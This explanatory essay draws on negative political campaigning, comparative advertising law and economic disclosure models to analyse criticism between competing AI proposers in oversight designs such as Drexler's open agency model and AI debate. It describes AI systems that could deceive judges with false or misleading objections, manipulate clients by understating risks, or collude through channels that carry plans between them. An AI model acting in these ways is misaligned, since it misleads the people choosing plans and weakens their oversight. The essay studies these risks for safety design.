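# Negative campaigning and comparative advertising as precedents for criticism between AI proposers

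## Criticism between rivals and the choice between AI plans

In negative campaigning, a political campaign criticizes an opponent instead of promoting its own candidate. In comparative advertising, a company compares its product with that of a competitor the audience can identify. Both often involve disparagement, meaning any statement, true or false, that lowers a rival's standing. Political scientists and marketing researchers have spent decades measuring how these attacks affect the people who hear them, and courts and regulators have rules for false ones.

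Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, now face a similar problem. In some of their designs, several AI systems compete to offer the best plan for a task. Each competing system is a proposer, which offers a plan or an answer and gains if the judge accepts it. The judge is the person or AI model that decides which offer to accept. A critic is an AI system that argues for or against another system's offer, and it can be either a rival proposer or a separate system with no offer of its own. If proposers may act as critics, they may tell the judge about flaws that nobody else would have found, but they may also allege flaws that do not exist.

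### The open agency design

The open agency design comes from Eric Drexler, whom Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, calls one of the godfathers of nanotechnology. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, online by February 2023, argues against the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent that forms its own goals, plans effectively in secret, and then acts. He proposes something closer to a company or a government department. People state a goal, and several generative models (systems that produce text, images or designs on request) write plans for reaching it. Critics help people sort through the plans and reject most of them. Specialized systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under budgets and deadlines, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

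People still make the choice, as Drexler says explicitly in *Role Architectures*, a follow-up from March 2023. AI systems only evaluate the options and explain them. The roles are jobs, and one large model could in principle do all of them, since similar roles may need only different prompts. A proposer and its critic could therefore be two copies of the same model with different instructions. This avoids building a separate model for each role, but it leaves open how independent the criticism would be.

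Drexler assumes that these systems usually do roughly what people intend but occasionally make serious mistakes, and he wants the division of labor to keep those mistakes small. Some readers of the original post were unconvinced. One objected that an open agency would be slow, and that each part would have a reason to seek a larger budget even if it behaved well. A commenter who defended the design guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware to run, which a company might accept if it were held responsible for its AI's failures.

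A plan's author also has to get someone to pick the plan, and Drexler saw trouble there early. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, considers an AI adviser whose developers optimize its advice for good results. Write p for the probability that the client takes the advice. The expected result is then

p × (result if the client accepts) + (1 − p) × (result if the client refuses).

An adviser whose advice beats the alternative can raise this total by improving the advice or by raising p, the probability that the client accepts. It can raise p, for example, by understating the drawbacks and risks until a fallible client agrees. Drexler proposes optimizing only for the result given that the client accepts. This removes p from the objective, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client into accepting.

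The remedy works as long as nobody rewards the adviser for being popular. Drexler concedes that when developers compete and measure success by demand, the most appealing advice will often be harmful. Proposers that gain by winning are in that position because they benefit from a higher p, which they can get by overselling their own plans or running down everyone else's.

### Whether a rival should be the critic

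Drexler's accounts differ on which models write critiques. In the 2023 post, the critics are separate from the models that write plans. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the plan-writing models "compete to develop brilliant proposals and critiques", while a second group of systems competes to point out problems to the people who choose. In his *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which Clark covered in January 2026, the plan-writing models again compete on "sharper critiques". Drexler does not specify whether a model should critique its rivals' plans, and he gives no rule for handling wrong critiques.

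In a hypothetical case, a city has to replace the pumps that lift its drinking water out of a reservoir. Three proposers, A, B and C, each submit a plan, and the head of the water department is the judge. Proposer A also objects that B's plan will fail in a drought.

The department head should probably want to hear A's criticism of B's plan. A used the same reservoir data to write its own plan, so it is well placed to notice what B missed, and it has an incentive to look because it gains if B loses. But A gains just as much from an objection that only sounds right. The city could instead forbid proposers to criticize each other and bring in a separate critic with no plan of its own. That critic would have less to gain from inventing flaws, but also less to gain from finding real ones. If the city rewarded it for the flaws it reported, it would again have a reason to invent them.

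Another argument for letting rivals criticize each other is that a critic can defect from collusion by exposing a bad plan. If the three proposers coordinated to pass a plan that was bad for the city, choosing among them would not protect anyone. Drexler's argument, first published in the 2019 report and reprinted in 2025, is that collusion is fragile. A few similar systems that communicate freely and interact repeatedly can collude easily, but collusion is much harder among many different systems with adversarial objectives, narrow channels of communication and one-off decisions, particularly if a single defector can spoil the scheme.

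Two of those conditions are hard to meet when proposers criticize each other, however. A cannot criticize B's plan without reading it, and any channel that carries plans and objections between proposers might also carry something else. The city could route everything through the judge, but that would narrow the channel, not close it. The other difficulty is one-off decisions. A politician who lies about an opponent has to face the same voters and reporters next month, and a brewer has to sell beer next year, but a proposer that starts each task with no memory of the last one has no reputation of its own to protect. The commenter who estimated the hardware costs replied that the logs remain and that people will stop using a model once they catch it in a deception. This is only a partial answer, because it deters a false attack only if somebody eventually checks.

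### An attack on a governor and an attack on a beer

In the 1988 US presidential election, Vice President George H. W. Bush ran against Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts. Bush's commercial *Harbor*, which first aired on September 13, is a clear example of negative campaigning. In the Museum of the Moving Image's transcript, the narrator recalls that Dukakis had once called Boston Harbor an open sewer, charges that as governor he "had the opportunity to do something about it but chose not to", and calls the harbor the dirtiest in America. The commercial includes nothing about Bush's own environmental plans. It ends with a warning that Dukakis promises to do for America what he has done for Massachusetts.

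Dukakis did not counterattack until late in the campaign because he hoped voters would dismiss Bush's attacks as unfair. He eventually answered Bush on the harbor with a commercial that the Museum of the Moving Image lists as *Bay*. He opened it with the words "Bush's False Advertising" on the screen, then accused Bush's administration of cutting the money for cleaning up the harbor.

In a comparative advertising campaign that began in early 2019, Anheuser-Busch said that it brews Bud Light with rice, while the maker of Miller Lite and Coors Light uses corn syrup. That company, now called Molson Coors, responded with advertisements claiming that the difference made its beers taste better, and it also sued. In the appeals court's opinion, *Molson Coors Beverage Company USA LLC v. Anheuser-Busch Companies, LLC*, Easterbrook (2020) notes that the companies regularly attack each other's beers.

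The corn syrup campaign is comparative advertising even by the strict definition of the US Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising. The commission applies the term only to ads that compare brands on price or objectively measurable attributes and identify the other brand by name, picture or other distinctive information. According to EBSCO's *Federal Trade Commission Begins to Endorse Comparative Advertising*, the commission formally endorsed the practice in 1979, including disparagement, as long as the comparison is neither false nor deceptive.

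Some attacks are borderline cases under that definition. For the February 2026 Super Bowl, the AI company Anthropic made a commercial announcing that ads were coming to AI, but not to its chatbot Claude. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam*, calls it a direct shot at OpenAI. Yet the commercial named nobody, according to Heise's *Anthropic jabs at OpenAI with Super Bowl ad*, so to recognize the target, viewers had to know that OpenAI was about to put ads into ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recognized it and called the commercials misleading.

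### True, false and misleading

The harbor attack can be criticized as both false and misleading, which are different complaints. Much of it was true. Moore, a scientist who had studied tumors in the harbor's flounder since 1986, writes in *Boston "Harbor of Shame" Successfully Ends 30-Year Cleanup* that Bush was right about the pollution, since Boston had dumped barely treated sewage there for decades. The claim that Dukakis chose to do nothing is much weaker. WHYY's *Before he was ‘kinder, gentler,’ Poppy Bush pioneered TV ad lies*, an opinion column by a journalist who covered the campaign, points out that Dukakis had created an agency to clean up the harbor in 1986, and that President Reagan vetoed a bill in 1987 that would have helped pay for the work. The column also says the advertising showed a real sign warning swimmers of radiation, but the sign had stood at a Navy yard where crews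 repaired nuclear submarines, not at Boston Harbor.

In the beer case, Molson Coors acknowledged the literal claim, that it used corn syrup and Anheuser-Busch did not. It complained that drinkers would conclude that the finished beer contains corn syrup, when the syrup is there to supply sugar that yeast turns into alcohol. The trial judge forbade Anheuser-Busch to suggest that the beer contains it. In May 2020 the appeals court lifted the restrictions on Bud Light's advertising and packaging because Molson Coors listed corn syrup among its own ingredients. The ground was narrow, that a seller may say or imply about a rival what the rival says about itself, so the ruling leaves open that a true statement can mislead. The law firm Reed Smith (2020) explains in a note on the case that US courts recognize literally false advertising and true-but-misleading advertising as separate categories.

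The drought objection could belong to any of these categories. It is true if B's intake, the opening through which the pumps draw water, is so high that the reservoir has dropped below it in past droughts. If the intake is low enough for the worst drought on record and the rest of the plan is sound, A has made a false objection, which is a claim that a sound plan, answer or product has a flaw. Now suppose A writes only that B's pumps will shut down if the water falls below five meters, and this is true of all three plans because they use the same intake. The department head checks the claim, finds it true, and marks B down for a weakness that every plan shares.

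This last version is the hardest to police. One common safeguard is a substantiation rule, which requires a speaker to hold evidence for a claim, usually before making it. Such a rule would catch the false objection, or at least require A to produce the reservoir records. It would not stop the misleading one, because A has good evidence for what it wrote. The department head lacks the same fact about the other two plans, and C, or B in its own defense, could supply it.

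### What an attack can change

Suppose the city asks 100 residents which plan they prefer. Before hearing the objection, 40 choose A, 35 choose B and 25 choose C. After hearing it, 37 choose A, 25 choose B, 33 choose C, and 5 would rather keep the old pumps.

The target effect is the change in support for the option under attack, here a loss of 10 for B. The backlash effect is the support an attacker loses by attacking. For A it must be at least 3, and more if A also picked up some of B's former supporters. A spillover effect is a change in support for an option that neither attacked nor was attacked, here a gain of 8 for C. A spillover can also be negative, for instance if residents begin to wonder whether C's pumps would also fail in a drought.

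The 5 residents who have turned against the whole idea may be showing general distrust, which is lower trust in every option, including those that nobody attacked. Counts of support can miss this, because the totals might barely change if all 100 residents trusted all three plans less but still picked one. To detect general distrust, researchers have to ask about trust directly.

These numbers don't measure whether the attack did any good. B loses 10 supporters in this example whether its plan is doomed or sound. The most important effect for the city is whether hearing A makes the department head, as judge, better or worse at telling which plan will keep the water running. An attack can greatly reduce support for its target and leave the judge more mistaken, and a true warning can lose the attacker more support than it loses the target.

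Studies of these effects use different scales, so researchers often convert the results into an effect size (d), the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely individual answers spread around their average. If residents who heard the objection give B's plan an average rating of 5 out of 10, those who did not hear it give it a 6, and the standard deviation is 2 points, then d is 0.5.

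Experiments on AI critics add two procedures. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed as a safety method in 2018, AI systems argue against each other before a judge. In consultancy, the comparison condition, one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. Under consultancy, the department head might hear only B argue for B's pumps, and drought might never come up.

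## When a rival's criticism carries information

Proposer A wants the city's pump contract, so the department head knows that A would like B's plan to look bad. A's objection can still be informative, depending on how much more often A objects to flawed plans than to sound ones. Given those two rates, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, can be used to calculate how much the objection should change the department head's estimate that B's plan is flawed.

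Suppose 30% of plans have a serious flaw, and rivals object to 90% of the flawed plans and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 plans, the 300 flawed ones draw 270 objections and the 700 sound ones draw 70. The chance that a plan under attack is flawed is therefore

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%.

Silence is informative too. Of the 660 plans that draw no objection, only 30 are flawed, which is under 5%.

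Now suppose rivals discover that objections win contracts, and they start objecting to 90% of the sound plans as well. They attack 900 of the 1,000 plans, and 270 of those are flawed. That is 30%, exactly the chance before anybody objected, so the objections carry no information. (Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a flaw by the ratio of the two objection rates. The ratio was 9 and is now 1.)

A department head who understands this can ignore objections. But a head who still believes that rivals object to only 10% of sound plans will think each of the 900 attacked plans is 79% likely to be flawed, and may reject them all, including 630 sound ones. Of the 100 plans left, 30 are flawed, the same share as in the original pile. If there are only three plans and rivals attack all of them, the city may end up with no pumps.

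The city can fix this without making anyone more honest. If a check removes nine in ten false objections and keeps all the true ones, 63 false objections remain beside 270 true ones. A plan that still faces an objection then has a 270/333, or about 81%, chance of being flawed. But the check must also keep true objections. If it removed half of them too, the figure would fall to 68%, and about a fifth of the plans with no remaining objection would be flawed.

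The calculation takes the objection rates as given, but proposers choose when to object. Economists have modeled that choice, and their models differ mainly in their assumptions about lying.

### Facts that nobody can fake

The most optimistic assumption is that interested parties can hide facts but can't invent them. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985; journal version 1986) used this assumption to examine the conventional wisdom that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a decision maker doesn't need competition if they are strategically sophisticated and know which facts matter and what the parties want.

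Sanchirico (2001), in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, uses a small game to show how a listener can learn the truth from someone who wants to hide it. The truth is a number from one to ten. The speaker knows it is three and wants the listener to believe it is as high as possible. The speaker may report a range, such as two to five, but the range has to contain the true number. The listener announces in advance that she will assume the true number is the lowest in the range. The speaker's best reply is then a range that starts at three, so she learns the true number.

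The department head could treat B the same way and assume the worst about anything B leaves vague. But this works only if the head knows what to be suspicious about. Someone who has never heard of pumps running dry will not notice that B's plan omits the depth of the intake.

A rival can help here. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally ensure full revelation when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but that it reduces the need for both knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* restates the condition for full revelation as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. In the city's contest, A wants the head to know if B's intake is too high, and B wants the head to know if it is low enough, so one of them will produce the measurement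 either way.

That condition fails when all three plans share a flaw. If the city would run out of water in a drought under every plan, no proposer gains by saying so, and only someone who preferred to keep the old pumps would want the city to find out.

The cost of presenting evidence also matters. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) keeps the rule against lying but lets each party hold different evidence, or none. Suppose disclosure is expensive, for example because lawyers have to sort through documents. A party then pays to disclose only when its evidence is clearly more favorable than what the decision maker would assume from silence. If a second party joins, the first expects the second's evidence, on average, to move the decision maker's belief toward what the first party's own evidence shows, so it has less reason to pay for disclosure. Both parties disclose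 less, and the decision maker can end up worse off with two parties than with one, even if the parties want opposite things. The effect reverses if hiding evidence is expensive instead, perhaps because an auditor may discover it later. Each party then discloses more when there are others.

None of this holds if a speaker can lie outright. Sanchirico points out that such a speaker will respond to the listener's rule by reporting that the number is exactly ten.

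### One message each

Polborn and Yi (2006), in *Informative Positive and Negative Campaigning*, apply a similar assumption to elections. The details here come from their earlier working paper, Polborn and Yi (2004), *A rational choice model of informative positive and negative campaigning*. They argue for allowing attacks because some information can only come from an opponent. A candidate can show voters a diploma or a policy platform but can't prove that there is no scandal, because there are too many places to look. An opponent who finds a scandal can show it to voters. The same seems true of plans, since B can document its pumps' capacity but can't demonstrate that its plan has no flaws.

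In the model, two candidates compete for the vote of one decisive voter. Each has one quality they can demonstrate, such as experience, and one hidden quality that only the opponent can reveal, such as integrity. The voter wants the candidate with the higher combined quality. Both candidates know all four values, but each may send only one message because voters' attention is limited. The message must be true and concern either the candidate's own demonstrable quality or the opponent's hidden one.

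Put every quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Write w for A's demonstrable quality and v for B's hidden quality. Polborn and Yi show that attacking instead of self-promotion changes A's estimated lead over B by

3/2 × [(1 − v) − w].

So A attacks when B's shortfall from perfection, 1 − v, is larger than w. If w is 0.2 and v is 0.4, A attacks. The voter learns that B's hidden quality is 0.4, but also infers that A had little to promote, and lowers the estimate of w from 0.5 to 0.3. A would have done worse by promoting itself. The voter would have seen the 0.2 and concluded that A, with so little to promote, would have attacked unless it had found almost nothing wrong with B.

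If w is 0.8 instead, A promotes itself. The voter can then infer that v is at least 0.2, and raises their estimate of v from 0.5 to 0.6. B benefits because A did not criticize it, even though B's hidden quality is only 0.4.

Polborn and Yi also calculated the effect of banning attacks. When the hidden quality varies as much as the demonstrable one, a ban lowers the winner's expected quality from 97.3% to 94.6% of what a perfectly informed voter would achieve. When the hidden quality varies five times as much, the drop is from 99.6% to 82.3%. A ban therefore does little harm unless the important facts are ones that candidates cannot prove about themselves. A different rule for choosing messages would do slightly better with exactly as many attacks, so the model does not imply that candidates attack at the right moments.

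This comparison assumes that attacks are truthful. Polborn and Yi admit that candidates often distort their opponents' records, but they argue that an outright lie does great harm to the candidate who told it if someone exposes it, and that attacks also prompt the press to investigate. Without those pressures, the model gives no reason to believe an attack. The model also assumes that voters consider what the candidates left out. A naive voter who heard A's attack in the first example would learn the truth about B but still believe that A was average.

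Two other limits matter more for a contest like the city's. First, Polborn and Yi expect too few attacks when there are three or more candidates, because a candidate who exposes a rival also helps everyone else in the race. They argue this informally, outside their model. If A uses its one message to criticize B's intake, C benefits without using its own. Second, a candidate may attack to expose a rival or merely to keep attention off himself. This happens in Bhattacharya (2016), *Campaign Rhetoric and the Hide-&-Seek Game*, because the candidates' choices determine whom the public discusses. A weak proposer could raise a true but minor objection to B so that the department head spends the afternoon on B's plan.

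### The price of a false objection

When proposers can lie, their criticism carries information only if something deters false claims more than true ones. Barigozzi, Garella and Peitz (2009) argue in *With a Little Help from My Enemy* that the threat of a lawsuit does this in comparative advertising.

In their model, buyers know that an established firm's product is good but don't know the quality of a newcomer's product. The newcomer has a fairly reliable idea of its own quality. It can buy ordinary advertising with no testable content, or it can claim that its product is as good as the established one. Only the comparison gives the established firm the right to sue. If it sues, a court discovers the true quality, and the newcomer pays damages if its product is worse.

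Buyers learn nothing from ordinary advertising in this model. A bad product costs as much to make as a good one, so a newcomer with a bad product gains just as much from looking good and can afford the same campaign. Comparative advertising, however, exposes the two kinds of newcomer to different risks. Buyers can infer that a newcomer who gives a competitor the right to sue expects to win the case.

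The general condition for deterring a lie takes one line to derive. Let G be what A expects to gain from a false objection before any penalty, q the chance that somebody detects it, and F the penalty. Lying brings A an expected G − qF, and keeping quiet brings nothing. A false objection therefore does not pay when

q × F > G.

Suppose the contract would earn A $1 million, and a false objection raises A's chance of winning it by 20 percentage points. G is then $200,000. The penalty has to exceed $800,000 if the city detects one false objection in four, but only about $222,000 if it detects nine in ten.

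Barigozzi and colleagues have the same condition with more terms. When the established firm sues only on evidence of low quality, a newcomer that knows its product is bad stays away from the comparison if

(chance of detection) × (damages + legal costs) ≥ (extra profit from passing as good) − (advertising spending).

The logic predates both versions. Sanchirico traces the usual economic treatment of trials to Gary Becker's 1968 model of law enforcement, in which detection is an imperfect signal of the crime.

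The calculation above assumes that A keeps the contract even after somebody exposes the lie. If the city checks objections before it chooses, a detected lie earns nothing, and A's expected payoff becomes (1 − q)G − qF. A much smaller penalty then deters lying. If nine in ten lies are detected, anything above about $22,000 is enough. Similarly, Barigozzi and colleagues argue that a comparative ad can be a credible signal even without damages if the court rules before customers buy.

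A penalty can also be too high, because honest critics make mistakes. Suppose A sincerely believes its objection and expects to gain the same $200,000, but has a 5% chance of being wrong and penalized. A will still speak up if 5% of the penalty is less than $200,000, so the penalty must be below $4 million. If the city detects one lie in four, it has to set the penalty between $800,000 and $4 million. The range shrinks as detection gets less accurate, and it disappears when the city punishes honest critics as often as liars.

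The advertising model gives an uncomfortable example of this, because its court can observe quality but not good faith. In the equilibrium where the established firm sues only on evidence of low quality, newcomers that know their products are bad never make the comparison. So the firm sues only newcomers that believed their own claims, and the court rules against all of them.

Someone also has to detect false criticism. Barigozzi and colleagues rely on the competitor, which may know more about the product than a regulator does and has an incentive to sue whenever damages exceed its legal costs. B is even better placed to spot a false objection, since it knows its own intake. But B has a reason to deny true objections as well, so the department head learns little from a denial unless B also faces a penalty for false ones. In the model, a firm that sues wrongly pays its own legal costs and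 may have to cover the newcomer's.

Barigozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism works less well when courts make errors or set damages at the wrong level. Damages that are too low don't deter anyone, and damages that are too high encourage the established firm to sue too often, so newcomers stop making comparisons. They also discuss vague claims, which courts can't test but which buyers who are not used to aggressive marketing may take as real comparisons. Sometimes neither rivals nor regulators notice a misleading claim. Barigozzi and colleagues cite the maker of the fruit drink Ribena, which misled customers for decades until two schoolgirls in New Zealand tested the drink for their chemistry homework.

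Swank (2000), in *Seeking Information*, is more doubtful about this approach. He argues that neither reputation nor penalties for lying always make interested parties tell the truth, and suggests that governments can set up their own agencies to gather information. For the city, that would mean hiring a separate critic. For an AI proposer, F would have to come from the operator, for example as a lower training score or exclusion from later contests.

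### Lies of different sizes

So far we have treated claims as either true or false, but many objections are exaggerations. For example, A might say that B's pumps will stop in any dry summer, when in fact they would stop only in the worst drought in twenty years.

Exaggeration does not have to mislead. In the model in *Non-comparative versus Comparative Advertising as a Quality Signal*, firms exaggerate their quality at a cost, and buyers still infer the true quality whenever the firms advertise. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) reaches a less reassuring result for a decision maker choosing between two options. Two advocates know how the options compare, and each wants a different one chosen. Each reports a number for the relative quality and faces a larger penalty the further that number is from the truth.

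Vaccari shows that the equilibria in which the decision maker always chooses correctly depend on implausible jumps in her beliefs. In the equilibria he considers plausible, each advocate sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. When one option is far better, both tell the truth, because the drawbacks of a lie big enough to change the decision would outweigh the benefit. The decision maker's mistakes happen in close cases, where a wrong choice does the least harm.

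Whether the parties can misreport affects how adversarial trials compare with inquisitorial ones, in which the judge investigates. According to Vaccari, the adversarial procedure was always superior in an earlier model by Hyun Song Shin, in which the parties present only verifiable information. Vaccari shows that the inquisitorial procedure can be better when the parties can misreport.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares one advocate with two. Suppose the department head hears only from B. B exaggerates when its plan is slightly worse than the alternative, so the head approves some plans that should have lost. If A can answer, the head makes fewer of these mistakes but starts rejecting some plans that should have won. The head gains overall when the two advocates have equally strong, opposite biases and lose equally by lying. The head also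 gains if A loses enough by lying. As that loss grows, the errors that A introduces disappear, while A's presence still restrains B.

Sanesi and Vaccari's case for the second advocate depends on which equilibrium one expects when B speaks alone. There are many, and their criterion selects the least informative. A sufficiently skeptical head could get nearly the whole truth from B, and would then do better without A. Choosing between hearing B alone and hearing both advocates is the theoretical version of choosing between consultancy and debate. To do without A, however, the head has to know how far to discount B's claims. The head who went on assuming a 10% rate of false objections lacked that kind of knowledge about A.

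## Who gains and who loses from an attack

Economists who model campaigns assume that candidates attack when doing so benefits them. Campaign consultants tend to believe that attacking usually helps, and the 1988 election is a favorite example. George H. W. Bush won comfortably after trailing by ten points, but the political scientist John Geer found that Bush had overcome Dukakis's lead before *Harbor* and his other attack commercials went on the air (cited in Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, 2007). Geer also found that Dukakis attacked as early and as often as Bush did, contrary to the usual story that he held back for too long.

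People also tend to forget the attacks that failed. The consultants who made the well-known Swift Boat commercials against John Kerry in the 2004 presidential election made another ad for the 2005 New Jersey governor's race. In that ad, the Democratic candidate's ex-wife criticized him. It backfired on the Republican, and the Democrat easily won what had been a close race.

### What 111 studies found

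Lau and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They looked for every study that compared a negative ad or campaign with a positive, neutral or less negative one. They also wrote to about 275 scholars to ask for unpublished work, because researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished. By mid-2006 the team had 111 studies with 294 findings, more than twice as many as in the review that Lau and others had published in 1999. Some of the studies were experiments with invented candidates, and others compared real Senate campaigns.

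They converted every finding into an effect size (d). This is simple for an experiment with two groups. Many field studies instead use regression, which estimates the effect of a campaign's tone while holding other factors constant, and report a t statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. For those, they used

d = 2t / √df,

where df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated. A t of 2 with 400 degrees of freedom gives a d of 4/20, or 0.2.

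They then made two corrections. The first weights each finding by its number of observations, so a survey of 6,000 people counts a hundred times as much as an experiment on 60. The second allows for random noise in people's answers, which increases the standard deviation and so makes d too small. The standard remedy is to divide d by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, the share of the variation in answers that is not noise. With a reliability of 0.64, a d of 0.12 becomes 0.15. Most studies did not report a reliability, so Lau and colleagues had to assume one, by a procedure they call somewhat arbitrary.

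| Outcome | Findings | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | Standard error of corrected d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the ad | 21 | .28 | .35 | .12 |
| Interest in the campaign | 10 | .07 | .00 | .01 |
| Knowledge about the campaign | 15 | .05 | .07 | .02 |
| Feelings about the target | 31 | .29 | .14 | .07 |
| Feelings about the attacker | 40 | −.37 | −.21 | .08 |
| Attacker compared with target | 10 | −.28 | −.13 | .27 |
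| Intended vote | 27 | −.03 | −.02 | .08 |
| Actual vote | 16 | −.14 | −.04 | .03 |
| Intended turnout | 21 | −.08 | −.02 | .02 |
| Actual turnout | 36 | −.01 | .03 | .01 |
| Political efficacy | 21 | −.05 | −.04 | .01 |
| Trust in government | 11 | −.07 | −.07 | .02 |
| Public mood | 10 | −.15 | −.04 | .06 |

The signs are easy to misread. In the first eight rows, a positive number is good for the attacker. The .14 for the target therefore means that people liked the target *less* after an attack, and the −.21 means that they liked the attacker less too. In the last five rows, a positive number means more turnout, more trust and so on. (Political efficacy is the feeling that ordinary people can influence politics.)

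These effects are small. If residents rated the pump plans out of ten with a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of d = .14 would lower the target's average rating by about 0.3 points, and an effect of d = .21 would lower the attacker's by about 0.4.

The two figures come from partly different studies, with different candidates, ads and questions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that attackers lose slightly more than they take away. Only ten findings compare the two candidates directly. Three favor the attacker, six are near zero, and one shows a very large backfire. Their corrected average is −.13 with a standard error of .27, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −.66 to +.40. Lau and colleagues make the same point in their results, but in their discussion they write that attacks usually hurt the attacker's rating more than the target's, which the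 ten findings don't support.

The corrections matter most for the target and the attacker, because the largest effects came from small studies. In a 1994 experiment on 451 people waiting for jury duty, an attack on an invented state senate candidate produced a d of 1.40 for the target and −1.52 for the attacker. A study of real Senate elections, with 6,110 survey respondents, found effects between .03 and .07 for the target and between −.01 and −.05 for the attacker. The difference is probably not only due to chance, because voters have other information about a real senator, while a single ad may be most of what they know about an invented one.

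Attacks also showed little advantage in winning votes. Of the 43 findings on intended or actual votes, 12 favored the attacker. Only five of those effects were sizable, and five similarly large ones went against the attacker. Nearly all of this evidence compares attacking with another use of the same campaign, usually self-promotion. An effect near zero therefore means that attack ads win about as many votes as the alternative, not necessarily that they win none.

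The turnout effects are near zero as well, even though influential experiments from 1994 had suggested that attacks keep voters at home.

Lau and colleagues tested these averages by combining findings from the same data, giving the largest studies less weight, and checking whether the results depended on the medium, the number of ads, or whether the attacker was a challenger or an incumbent. None of this consistently changed the results for candidates or votes. The largest effect in the table, on memory, may help explain why consultants believe in attacks anyway. Attacks make up only 30% to 40% of campaign messages, according to careful counts, but people remember them better. Lau and colleagues also suggest that because a campaign has one or two positive themes but many possible attacks, consultants spend most of their working time on attacks and give them too much credit when a candidate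 wins.

### One election, 59 experiments

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, repeated one experiment throughout the 2016 US presidential campaign. This avoided a problem with meta-analyses, which have to combine studies that differ in almost everything. In each of 29 weeks, the polling company YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. Some watched one or two current campaign ads, and others watched a car insurance ad. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. Altogether 34,000 people took part in 59 experiments on 49 ads.

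On average, an ad moved viewers' opinion of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, in the direction its makers wanted. That equals one viewer in twenty moving by one point. The average effect on vote intention was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones. They moved ratings by 0.017 points less (standard error 0.046) and vote intentions by 2.8 percentage points more (standard error 1.6). Neither difference is statistically significant, though the difference in vote intentions is consistent with a modest advantage for attacks.

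The experiments also show how small studies can make effects look large. Individual estimates ranged from nearly −0.5 to 0.43 on the five-point scale, according to the *Errata* and the original paper, mostly because each experiment was noisy. If journals had published only the statistically significant estimates, readers would have seen four apparently large effects, three of them in the wrong direction. This supports Lau and colleagues' decision to give small studies less weight.

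However, the favorability ratings do not measure the backlash effect. Coppock and colleagues report how an attack on Donald Trump changed opinions of Trump, but not how it changed opinions of Hillary Clinton. Trump was also the target in 30 of the 41 tests of attacks on the two nominees, and most viewers probably already had an opinion of him before seeing an ad.

The 2007 meta-analysis remains the usual reference on whether attacks win elections, and a review by the Polarization Research Lab concludes that later research has generally confirmed it. The lab goes further and advises candidates that if they attack, they will generally lose at least as much support as the opponent does. That may be true, but the meta-analysis had the least evidence on that comparison.

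### When there is a third candidate

If Bush's attacks drove a voter away from Dukakis in 1988, the voter could realistically choose Bush or stay home. In the city's contest, a resident who gives up on B's pumps can choose C's instead of A's.

Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari (2023), in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, set out a simple voting model for this case. Each voter has some attachment to one party and none to the others. Each party also has a general standing, which is the same for all voters and which campaigns can raise or lower. Write s for a voter's attachment to party A, and δ for a party's standing. The voter stays with A if

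s + δ(A) ≥ the larger of δ(B) and δ(C).

For example, 120 residents are divided among three pump plans, with 40 attached to each. The strength of attachment in each group is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the plans start with equal standing. A's objection lowers B's standing by 3 and A's own by 1. Residents attached to B by less than 3 abandon it, which is 30% of them, or 12 people. Residents attached to A by less than 1 also leave, which is 4 people. All 16 go to C, the only plan whose standing has not fallen. The objection succeeds in driving away some of B's supporters, but it leaves A with 36 supporters instead of 40.

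Without C in the contest, residents who have doubts about B can turn only to A, which has also lost standing, so they leave B only if their attachment to it is below 2. Eight residents leave B for A, and nobody leaves A. A therefore gains eight supporters from the same objection and reactions that lose it four when C is also a rival.

The model's result is somewhat exaggerated because its voters have no second preference. Even the slightest backlash sends all of B's former supporters to C, whereas in a real city some would prefer A's plan to C's. The model is still useful for deciding what to measure, and the researchers measured it twice.

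### An election in Cava de' Tirreni

The first test took place during the 2015 election for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a town of about 55,000 people in southern Italy. The incumbent, Marco Galdi, faced two main challengers, one of whom, Armando Lamberti, agreed to let the researchers randomize part of his campaign. For three weeks, 20 of his volunteers went door to door. In 18 of the town's 55 precincts, they promised more dialogue, competence and local services. In another 18, they criticized Galdi for old politics, waste, high taxes and debt. They did not visit the remaining 19.

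The other main challenger, who had neither attacked nor been attacked, got 27.6% of the vote in the precincts with the positive message and 3.7 percentage points more in those with the attack. Galdi's share was 0.4 points lower in the precincts with the attack and Lamberti's was 0.8 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Compared with the precincts that volunteers did not visit, the attack raised the uninvolved challenger's share by more than 3 points, while the positive message had no significant effect on it.

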